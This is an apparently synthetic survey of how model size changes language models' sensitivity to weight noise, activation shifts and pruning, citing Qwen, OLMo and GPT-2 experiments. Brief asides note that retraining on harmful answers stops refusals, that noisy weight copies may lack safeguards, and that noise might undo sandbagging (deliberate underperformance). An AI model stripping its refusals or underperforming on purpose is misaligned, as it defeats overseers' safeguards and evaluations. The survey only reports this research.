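# How Model Size Changes Sensitivity to Internal Perturbations

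## Internal perturbations and how to compare them across model sizes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a fixed collection of numbers. A small current model has about half a billion weights, and a large one has hundreds of billions. Noise, rounding, hardware faults and deliberate edits can all change the weights or the intermediate values that the network computes from them. The output may then stay the same, get slightly worse or become unusable. Larger models often tolerate such changes better than smaller ones, though there are exceptions, and some of the apparent advantage depends on how an experimenter sets the size of the change and scores the result.

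### The parts of a model and the ways to disturb them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a feed-forward block of units called neurons, which works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

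A network's weights are the same for every text, while its activations are the values it computes for a particular text. The residual stream and the outputs of neurons are activations. Model size, written N, is the number of weights, also called parameters. It is separate from D, the number of tokens in the training data, and confusing the effects of N and D is a problem in this literature.

An internal perturbation is any change to a network's weights or activations, as opposed to its input text. Eight kinds matter here:

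- Weight noise adds a small random number to every weight, so that 0.0312 becomes, say, 0.0307.
- An activation shift adds a vector to the residual stream, for instance at the last token position after layer 10.
- Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. With only sixteen permitted values, 0.0312 might round to 0.03.
- Pruning sets chosen weights permanently to zero, for instance the half that lie closest to zero already.
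- Ablation switches off a component during a run, such as one attention head, to see what it contributes.
- A bit flip is a memory fault that turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse.
- Steering adds a chosen vector during generation to change behaviour, for instance to pull every answer towards the subject of weddings.
- Retraining moves the weights by further training, for instance on a few hundred harmful answers until the model stops refusing.

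Results for one kind of perturbation may not hold for another. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) adds noise to each weight in proportion to its magnitude because the damage then grows smoothly with the amount of noise, whereas zeroing activations tends to cause sudden, total failure. The effect of noise also depends on where it is added. *APEX* (2026) trained classifiers on data with increasing shares of random labels and measured how much noise a prediction could withstand. Tolerance to activation noise fell steadily as the labels became more random, but tolerance to input or weight noise showed no consistent trend.

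### Random and directed perturbations

An experimenter draws a random perturbation, such as weight noise, without regard to its effect on the model. A directed perturbation, such as retraining, is chosen for its effect, usually by following a gradient, the direction in which the loss (the average penalty for poor next-token predictions) changes fastest. Quantization and pruning fall somewhere between, since good methods are designed to introduce errors that do little harm.

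The difference between the two is mostly geometric. All n weights of a model can be treated as one point in n-dimensional space, and a perturbation as an arrow of length r from that point. By Pythagoras, the squares of the arrow's n components add up to r². A random arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared component averages r²/n. Its typical component along any fixed direction, such as the one that does the most harm, is therefore r/√n. That is about r/22,000 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and about r/179,000 for one with 32 billion.

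A perturbation of length r aimed in the harmful direction puts all of r into that direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares worst-case and random perturbations to the input of a linear classifier. As the number of dimensions grew, the worst-case perturbation needed to change the answer stayed at length 0.1, while the random perturbation the classifier could tolerate kept growing. At 2,500 dimensions, the tolerable random perturbation was at least 15 times larger than the worst-case one.

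Language models show the same contrast in their weights. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared random directions with the worst direction an optimizer could find, using perturbations of equal length. Performance stayed level for some distance along the random directions but collapsed at the smallest step tested along the worst one.

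A larger model is safer from random noise, because the noise spreads over more dimensions, only if the total length r stays fixed. Most experiments fix something else. For example, *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) added noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For a model with n weights, this noise has a total length of about σ√n, which grows with the model and exactly cancels the dilution.

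| | 0.5 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Typical component along a fixed direction, total length r | r/22,000 | r/179,000 |
| Total length of noise with σ = 0.005 | 112 | 894 |
| Typical component of that noise along a fixed direction | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The argument also assumes a single harmful direction, but a model may have many. If k of the n directions do harm, a random perturbation of length r has a component of about r√(k/n) in them, and this component does not shrink in larger models if k grows in proportion to n. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives the matching result for an attacker with partial control of a linear classifier's input. If the attacker can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m out of d dimensions, changing the classification takes a perturbation about √(d/m) times the worst-case length. When m is one hundredth of d, the perturbation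 therefore needs to be only about ten times the worst-case length, however large d is.

### Expected damage from Gaussian weight noise

A short calculation covers all directions at once. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss and ε for the noise, with an independent draw of variance σ² for each weight. For small noise,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Each entry of H records how much the slope with respect to one weight changes when another weight moves. In plainer terms, H describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction around the current weights. Along certain perpendicular directions the curvature takes a simple form, one number for each, and these numbers are the eigenvalues of H. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace, Tr(H).

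Now average over the noise. At a minimum the gradient is zero; elsewhere the gradient term still averages to zero, because positive and negative draws cancel. In the last term, products of noise on two different weights also average to zero, and each squared draw averages σ². What remains is

expected increase in loss ≈ ½ σ² · Tr(H).

*PRISM* (2026) derives the same expression step by step for noise on a model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

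H is too large to compute in full for a language model, since half a billion weights would give 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries. Researchers instead estimate its trace by drawing several random vectors v, computing Hv for each with a few passes through the model, and averaging vᵀHv. This average converges to the trace as the number of draws grows.

Under this formula, whether a larger model is less sensitive to noise depends on how fast average curvature falls with size, which has to be measured. The trace is n times the average eigenvalue, so if the average curvature were the same at both ends of the Qwen2.5 range, noise of the same σ would raise the loss 64 times as much in the 32-billion-parameter model as in the 0.5-billion one. At fixed σ, the larger model is less sensitive only if average curvature falls faster than 1/n. If the perturbation's total length r is fixed instead, σ² is r²/n and the loss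 increase is ½r² times the average eigenvalue, so any fall in average curvature is enough.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that larger models might be easier to quantize. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, they argue that this should happen if the eigenvalues of H decay quickly enough, and they find fast decay. But their argument also needs the trace of the square root of H to grow more slowly than √N, and they infer from the spectra only that it grows more slowly than N. Even that is an extrapolation, because the spectra they show come from a model of 70 million parameters.

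There are also theoretical counterexamples. Orvieto and Kersting (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, show that small noise during training helps simple models but can make the variance explode in very wide networks, unless the noise is added to one layer at a time. Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, find that when a matrix is recovered from noisy measurements, extra parameters generally make the solutions more sensitive, though solutions with the same number of parameters differ substantially in sensitivity. Their result is at best an analogy for internal perturbations, because the noise is in the data and not in the weights.

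The formula also describes only small noise, and its accuracy guarantee weakens as models grow. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) bounds the error by a term that grows as (nσ²)^(3/2), multiplied by how quickly the Hessian changes as the weights change. Increasing the model from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights at fixed σ multiplies the first factor by 512, though the real error may be far smaller than the bound.

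Real models are also not exactly at a minimum. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on short Wikipedia passages and found very large negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downward. They call their plot of the spectrum only indicative because the model's training data are unknown. Negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace, so a small trace can hide large curvature. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of the surface x² − y², which curves up in one direction and down in the other. Its trace is zero, so the average damage is zero, although almost every individual step changes the height.

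The formula also assumes that the noise on each weight is independent of the rest, so it uses only the diagonal of H. Errors from rounding, pruning or retraining can be correlated across weights, and then the off-diagonal entries matter too. These entries were not small in a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, where Granziol and Juarev found that ignoring the curvature between layers gave an average relative error of 0.94 in the product Hv.

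### Choices that can create or hide a size effect

Theory does not settle how model size changes sensitivity to internal perturbations, so only experiments can answer the question. Each experiment needs a definition of what counts as the same damage in two models of different sizes.

Noise can be fixed in absolute terms, as Gan and Isola fixed it, or scaled to something in the model. Under a common rule, a layer's weights start training at a typical size of one over the square root of its width, which is about 0.032 for a layer 1,000 units wide and 0.014 for one 5,000 wide. Noise with σ = 0.005 is then 16% of a typical weight in the narrow layer and 35% in the wide one, so a fixed σ is a harsher test for the larger model, at least before training has moved the weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scaling the noise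 to the spread that each group of weights had at the start of training.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and sets the noise for each model by how far it displaces the hidden state, the activations inside the network. Later layers then receive a comparable disturbance in each model, but this method hides any advantage a larger model has in keeping weight noise from reaching its activations. Activation shifts also need to be made comparable, because a vector of length 10 is a large disturbance to a residual stream of length 50 and a slight one to a stream of length 1,000.

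Researchers can apply discrete damage (flipped bits, deleted weights, silenced heads) to either a fixed number or a fixed fraction of a model's parts. The same number is a smaller share of a larger model, while the same fraction means more broken parts. Which of two models ranks as more sensitive can depend on this choice.

The choice of score can also change which model looks more sensitive. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction quality, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and higher is worse. Suppose noise raises a small model's perplexity from 20 to 24 and a large model's from 8 to 10.4. The small model's perplexity rises by more points (4 against 2.4), but the large model's rises by a larger percentage (30% against 20%). The large model's loss also rises more, because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Springer and colleagues had a related difficulty when comparing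 the same small model after different amounts of training. The increase in perplexity under fixed noise grew steadily with training, but the perplexity after the noise first fell and then rose, because the model without noise was improving in the meantime.

Guessing sets a floor on accuracy scores. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, that floor is 25% because each question has four options. A small model scoring 30% can lose only five points before it reaches chance, while a large model scoring 75% can lose fifty, so counting lost points makes the small model seem more robust. Relative scores distort comparisons in a different way, because a one-point rise is a 20% improvement from a score of 5% but only a 1.25% improvement from a score of 80%. Chen and colleagues rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes comparable but hides how much each model could lose.

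They also found that the shape of the decline depends on the kind of score. Performance declines smoothly on scores computed from the model's probabilities, but stays flat and then drops abruptly on benchmarks that mark each generated answer right or wrong. This is partly because a right answer stays right until another answer becomes more probable, even as its probability advantage shrinks. Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't the full explanation, because the wording of an answer often changes within the flat region while the final result stays correct.

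### Differences that travel with size

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, and the most troublesome is the amount of training data. A 2022 rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter to make the best use of a computing budget. Developers now go far beyond that. Llama-3-8B, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. When all members of a family see the same data, the smallest has the most tokens per parameter. This matters because Springer and colleagues found that, at a fixed model size and noise level, noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens. They also found that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-1B performed worse after instruction tuning if it had been pretrained on more than about 2.5 trillion tokens, while the 7-billion version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion. The difference could be due to size,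 but it could equally be due to tokens per parameter, since 3 trillion tokens are 3,000 per parameter for the smaller model and about 430 for the larger.

Intermediate checkpoints, the saved states of a model during training, offer a partial remedy when developers publish them. Finzi and colleagues took checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, at the point where each model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. They had to interpolate for the two smallest models, which reached that point so early in training that few checkpoints were near it. Springer and colleagues point out that checkpoints from a single run also differ in their final learning rate (the size of each update), not only in their data, because training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end. For their controlled experiments, they trained separate small models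 and lowered the learning rate to zero in each.

The training recipe can change a model's robustness even when its size stays the same. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model with Gaussian noise on its weights, and it tolerated such noise far better than the same model with ordinary training. Results from a large model with an unusual recipe may therefore not generalize to other large models.

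The effect of model size is hard to separate from that of model family. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, put typos and similar errors into the input text of five models and tracked the disturbance through their layers. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the early layers diverged strongly from their undisturbed state, and later layers reduced the difference. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, the difference grew with depth. Because the five models came from five families, this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Within Qwen2.5, the ratio of late to early divergence rose from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.10 at 14 billion, so the disturbance built up more in the larger models.

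However, two models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether we measure how far their activations move or how often their answers fail. In a further test, Llama-3-8B diverged about five times as much as Phi-3.5 at the final layer, yet it kept 87 to 90% of its correct answers, compared with 60 to 72% for Phi-3.5. These were input perturbations, but the same caution applies to internal ones.

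### Sparsity, redundancy and superposition

Three properties of networks come up repeatedly as explanations for an effect of size.

Sparsity means that most weights are near zero (weight sparsity) or that most units are inactive on a given input (activation sparsity). Deleting a near-zero weight or silencing an already inactive unit removes very little.

Redundancy means that several components or weight settings do the same job, so losing one changes little. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) offers redundancy as the explanation for why small networks with larger modules withstood weight noise better.

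In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Reading out one feature therefore also picks up some of any other feature active on the same input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the topic at length.

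## Shifting the residual stream in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Tests that shift the residual stream at a single token position suggest that larger models respond less to small shifts but switch more abruptly once a shift is big enough.

### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran ten-token passages of web text through GPT-2 small. They changed the residual stream at the last position after the first layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the change, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

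One version of the test rotated the vector, changing its direction but not its length. Rotating a real activation (one the model had computed from text) in a random direction barely changed the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting point was instead an artificial vector, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

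The direction of the push also mattered. A push towards another real activation, taken from an unrelated passage, left the plateau sooner than a push towards a random vector. Heimersheim and Mendel suspected that the model corrects small errors, and that a random push spreads too thinly over the model's features to overcome the correction. But they also allowed for a less interesting explanation of the plateaus, that GPT-2 behaves oddly when it receives vectors unlike those it normally computes.

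In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 1,000 pushes of each type. On average, the output changed fastest at a push length of 21 towards a real activation and 26 towards a random vector. The spread was about 5 in both cases, so the two groups overlap considerably. In September 2024, Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the original post that he had become less confident in the effect of direction, because the choice of random baseline might explain much of it. Giglemiani and colleagues drew their random targets in the same way as the original study, so their larger sample does not remove this doubt.

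They also found that artificial activations can reproduce the effect of direction without fully reproducing the flatness of the plateaus. They built these activations from the feature directions that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for breaking activations into simpler parts) had found in GPT-2. Pushes towards the best of them had almost the same effect as pushes towards real activations. But when pushes started from the artificial activations, the plateaus were less flat than those around real activations.

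### Interpolating between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended this work to models of different sizes. Their method needs two prompts. Call the residual-stream vectors at the last position after the first layer A for one prompt and B for the other. They run the model on the first prompt, replace A with the mixture A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers finish. Then they measure how far the residual stream after the last layer has moved from its value in the undisturbed run. If F stands for the remaining layers, this distance is

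d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖.

At α = 0 nothing has changed, and at α = 1 B has fully replaced A. Janiak and colleagues compute the distance at 50 evenly spaced values of α and divide by d(1), so every curve runs from 0 to 1. A model that responded evenly would give a straight line with a slope of 1. A maximum slope of 10 means that, at the steepest point, the output changes ten times as fast as on that line. Because of the spacing between measurements, the measured slope of a curve that never falls cannot exceed 49.

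They first tried a few handpicked pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the curve stayed flat, jumped, and then stayed flat again. For a pair that differed only in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. They concluded that dissimilar prompts sit in different stable regions, separated by a boundary, while similar prompts probably share a region.

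The last token seems to matter most. Random pairs of prompts with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while those with a maximum slope above 10 ended in different ones. After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still reflects mainly its own token, and the rest of the first prompt stays in place throughout, so the test may be close to gradually replacing one word with another.

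### Sharper boundaries in larger and longer-trained models

For the main comparison, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. They tested Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. In both families, larger models had a sharper median curve and a higher median maximum slope.

Training also sharpened the curves. Randomly initialized OLMo models gave nearly straight lines, so the architecture alone does not produce stable regions. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B, so more training of the same kind would probably not have let the smaller model catch up. This is some evidence that size matters separately from the amount of data. Janiak and colleagues titled a workshop version of the study *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more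 compute*, and compute depends on both model size and the number of training tokens.

A higher maximum slope could mean that existing boundaries have sharpened, or that there are more of them, so more pairs of prompts have one between them. Janiak and colleagues took the plane through three real activations and coloured each point by how closely the model's output there resembled its output for each of the three. For OLMo-7B, the map was a smooth blend of colours before training. During training, blocks of solid colour appeared and the borders between them became thinner. In some of their other maps, regions also appear to split, so both explanations may be partly right.

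Depth could account for some of the size effect. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32, so a shift after the first layer passes through 15 more layers in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, varied the number of layers between the shift and the measurement within a single model, GPT-2 Large. With more layers in between, the plateaus were flatter and the boundary was sharper. If each layer in both OLMo models made the boundary 5% steeper, 15 layers would about double the slope and 31 would multiply it by about 4.5.

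Qwen2 allows a cleaner comparison, because the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers. Any difference in slope between them must come from something other than depth. Janiak and colleagues describe the same sharpening in Qwen2 as in OLMo, but do not analyse depth separately.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the plateaus to the feed-forward blocks. The curves changed little when they held the attention heads' outputs constant during the interpolation, but the plateaus disappeared when they did the same to the feed-forward blocks. These blocks were most sensitive to their inputs at the boundary, where more neurons switched on or off per unit of distance. *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) describes a similar pattern in small classifiers, where training magnifies the space near decision boundaries and magnifies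 it least inside each region.

Stable regions are much larger than the regions bounded by individual neurons' sign changes, though. In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues counted hundreds or thousands of last-layer units that changed sign during an interpolation, while the output typically jumped only once.

They acknowledge that they tested only a handful of relatively small models. The curves were also smoother when they shifted the residual stream of Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer, although a clear jump remained. This fits the result on depth, since fewer layers were left to sharpen the boundary.

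The other limit is that Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and they give no reason. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, the main test model in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They measured the response at the second-to-last layer because the last one tends to behave atypically, whereas Janiak and colleagues measured it after the last layer. This difference might explain the disagreement, or the versions of Gemma might differ.

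### A steeper boundary is not a wider plateau

It would be natural to read these results as showing that larger models have wider plateaus, but the maximum slope does not measure width. Suppose that the output stays constant, changes at a steady rate across a boundary, and then stays constant again. Three invented cases show how slope and width can differ:

| Centre of the jump (α) | Maximum slope | End of the first plateau (α) |
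|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.175 |

From the top row to the middle row, the slope of the boundary quadruples, but the plateau lengthens by only 19%. The bottom row has the same slope as the middle row, but its plateau is less than half as long as the top row's.

The top two rows also show why sharper boundaries make a model less sensitive to shifts of one length and more sensitive to shifts of another. At α = 0.45, the model with a slope of 5 has gone a quarter of the way to its new output, while the model with a slope of 20 has not moved. At α = 0.525, the first model has gone 62.5% of the way and the second has gone all the way.

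Two more choices make the curves hard to convert into a general measure of robustness. Dividing by d(1) has the same drawback as the rescaling that Chen and colleagues used. α is a fraction of the distance between two activations, and that distance may vary with model size.

Larger models may even have narrower plateaus along some paths. Janiak and colleagues saw less difference between similar and dissimilar prompts in the larger Qwen2 models, and they suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, a larger model might divide the same space into more regions. They did not directly estimate the number or size of the regions, but they propose this as further work.

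No published study seems to compare plateau width across model sizes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim come closest. They measured the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest rotation that changes later activations by more than a set threshold. They used it to test whether six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters respond differently to feature directions. But the models come from different families, and the threshold varies between pairs of directions. For each pair, it is half of the smaller of the two directions' largest responses. The researchers had tried a single threshold for all directions but abandoned it because, by one measure, the response to the most sensitive directions was about 70 times the response to the least sensitive. The angles therefore can't be compared directly between small and large models.

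A proper test would use several models from one family and a threshold on a measure that applies to all of them, such as the KL divergence of 0.5 that Heimersheim and Mendel used in GPT-2. It would also need to account for the width of the residual stream, which is 896 dimensions in Qwen2-0.5B and 3,584 in Qwen2-7B. The same random rotation would be spread over four times as many dimensions in the larger model, and this alone could make its plateaus look wider. Pushing towards other real activations would largely avoid this problem.

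More recent work confirms that the boundaries exist in newer models but does not show how they vary with size. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They moved around a circle through two activations and recorded how fast the output of a later layer changed. Pairs of real activations generally had a stretch of rapid change between them, while pairs of artificial vectors with similar statistics generally did not. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair about 94 to 99.6% of the time.

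### Shifts aimed at a weak spot

A plateau offers much less protection against a shift chosen for its effect. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer to find harmful changes to the token embeddings of Pythia models. In the 160-million-parameter model, the attack changed about 93% of next-token predictions. The remaining robustness depended on massive activations, a few values in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. When the researchers set the six largest to zero, the share of predictions the attack left unchanged fell from 6.6% to 1%. Zeroing six random activations barely changed that share.

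They argue that these large values keep a model's activations away from the points where neurons switch on or off. In Pythia-1.4B, robustness to the attack rose during training as the massive activations grew, and they report the same trend at other sizes. This trend occurs within each model's training, so it does not imply that larger models end up more robust.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, examined the most sensitive direction of each layer in two Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Before training, a typical layer stretched a small disturbance in that direction about twice as much as it stretched the residual stream itself. After training, the factor was about ten in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The sensitive directions of successive layers were poorly aligned, so the sensitivity of the whole model grew much less than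 it would have with good alignment. Farid's averages imply that the largest total stretch rose from roughly 200-fold to roughly 1,000-fold in both models, although one has twice as many layers as the other. Two small models and eight prompts provide little evidence about a trend with size.

Shifting the residual stream can also improve accuracy in models of widely different sizes. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* trained one vector per layer, separately for each model and task, and added it to the residual stream at every position, whatever the input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62% to about 75% across 18 models, the largest of which had more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. However, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) used a simpler method to create steering vectors and found weaker effects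 in larger models.

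## Adding random noise to the weights

Noise on the weights disturbs every layer at every token, while a shift in the residual stream disturbs a model at one point. Larger models usually tolerate weight noise better too. In the widest test so far, most noisy copies of a 32-billion-parameter model did at least as well as the original on two math tasks, while few or no noisy copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter model did. Longer training makes a model of a given size easier to damage.

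### Noisy copies that match the original

Gan and Isola made hundreds of noisy copies of each of their Qwen2.5 models, using σ = 0.005 at every size. They scored the copies on tasks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by combining other numbers with arithmetic. They summarized the results as the solution density,

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

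where θ stands for the original weights, ε for the noise and s for the score. In words, δ(m) is the probability that a noisy copy beats the original by at least m. At m = 0, a copy that only equals the original also counts.

Gan and Isola made 500 noisy copies of each model for this test. On GSM8K, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion. On Countdown, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that beat the original by a stricter margin, such as five points, also rose with size. Gan and Isola conclude that good solutions to particular tasks are rare around a small model's weights and common around a large model's. They call a region crowded with such solutions a thicket.

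A more modest reading is that noise does less harm to a large model. If noise changed the result on 40 of 200 questions, and each change was equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, the noisy copy would be no better than the original on average. It would still match or beat the original about 56% of the time, and gain five or more percentage points about 8% of the time. The densities of 60% and 64% are not far above 56%.

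Both readings imply that the large model usually loses little. But the density does not measure how much the other copies lose, because a copy that falls one question short counts the same as one that produces gibberish. The smallest model's result on Countdown is also hard to interpret, because the original solved only about 0.1% of the problems and noise could barely lower its score.

Chen and colleagues looked at the losses more directly, by tracking scores as the noise grew. The level region that comes before the collapse widened with model size, and the smallest Qwen model had none, so its performance declined smoothly. They also tested how common this was in Qwen2.5-7B, using refusals of harmful requests as the score. At σ = 0.01, twice the noise that Gan and Isola used, they concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the score unchanged. (That is a result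 about random noise, and a dense supply of nearby solutions could still include some without the safeguards.)

The amount of noise a model tolerated before its performance dropped depended on the skill as well as the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, coding ability failed at lower noise than refusals did, while in the Mistral model tested, refusals were among the more fragile abilities. The result of comparing model sizes could therefore depend on the task.

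### What a fixed σ means in a wider model

At σ = 0.005, the noise vector is eight times as long in the 32-billion-parameter model as in the 0.5-billion one. The larger model's weight vector is longer too, so the disturbance is not necessarily eight times as large. It is more useful to compare the noise with the signal inside one layer.

Each unit in a layer of width d adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the weights a typical size of w, with varying signs, the sum has a typical size of w√d. Random noise of typical size σ on each weight adds an error of about σ√d. The relative error is therefore about σ/w, so for a fixed σ it changes with width only if w does.

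If the weights keep their usual starting size of about 1/√d, where d is the model's width, the noise causes an error of about 15% per layer in the smallest model (896 units wide) and 36% in the largest (5,120 units wide). The largest model also has 64 layers in which errors can build up, compared with 24 in the smallest. On these assumptions, Gan and Isola gave the largest model the harder test, and scaling the noise to the weights would make the size effect stronger.

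These assumptions may not hold. Some developers initialize all weights with the same spread regardless of model width, which would make the relative error equal before training, and training then changes the weights. Repeating the experiment with noise scaled to each model's trained weights would settle the question.

### Specialists, and a small model of curves

Gan and Isola also asked whether a copy that improves on one task tends to improve on others. They ranked 500 noisy copies of each model on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and computed the correlation between every pair of rankings. Their measure, spectral discordance, is 1 minus the average correlation. It is 0 if every task ranks the copies identically and 1 if the correlations average zero. With seven tasks, it can reach 7/6 if the average correlation is negative.

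Discordance rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola take this as evidence that the copies are specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others.

But discordance could also rise with model size without any specialists, if noise damages larger models less. If noise breaks some copies of a small model and leaves others intact, the broken ones will rank low on every task, so the rankings will agree across tasks. If it breaks hardly any copies of a large model, the rankings will depend on small differences in score, many of them due to chance, and the agreement will disappear.

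To find out where thickets come from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue one-dimensional curves. They gave it the first part of a straight line and compared the continuations from 1,000 noisy copies, with σ = 0.002. What the copies did depended on the training:

- With no training, the noise hardly changed the predictions, and no copy came close to the line.
- With training on six kinds of curve, including sine waves, straight lines and sawtooths, the copies continued the line in many different ways. The best were much closer to it than the original network was.
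- With training on straight lines alone, the original was already almost perfect, and noise could not improve it.

This experiment shows that varied training data can produce a thicket in a network far simpler than a language model. It compares kinds of training, so it does not test the effect of size. Gan and Isola leave open whether variety is also the cause of thickets in language models.

### The same gains without noisy weights

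Gan and Isola turned their finding into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, and scores each on 200 example questions. It keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. On Countdown, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 10.8% to 63.6%. RandOpt did not help a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters and helped Qwen2.5-0.5B only a little on the same task. The gains grew quickly starting at about 1.5 billion parameters.

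Some of the improvement was only in formatting. In Qwen2.5-3B, the vote gained 19.0 points on GSM8K from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. Gan and Isola think it unlikely that the noise might be undoing sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), partly because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public.

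*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., 2026) reproduced the gains and then added noise to smaller and smaller parts of the model. With noise on all its weights, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct improved from 66.6% to 90.8% on Countdown. Noise in any single layer recovered much of that improvement, and later layers worked best. Noise in just one component of the first layer, such as a single weight matrix, still recovered at least 85% of the improvement.

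Finally, Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's output scores. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. For each member of the ensemble, they added a random number to each token's logit and kept the same random numbers for every word and every question. One member might always be slightly more likely to produce "so", for instance, and another "therefore". They then selected the best 50 members and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

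The table gives their results on Countdown, obtained with the original code and 5,000 members for each kind of noise. The last column comes from a simpler method, which has the unchanged model answer each question 50 times with some randomness and takes the most common answer.

| Model | Original | Noise on weights | Noise on logits | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
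| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Noise on the logits did significantly better than noise on the weights in three of 28 combinations of model and task, and significantly worse in three. The other 22 showed no clear difference. On Countdown, voting over repeated answers was enough for the two larger models. For the two smaller models, choosing good ensemble members in advance also helped, because most answers were too unreliable for a vote without this selection.

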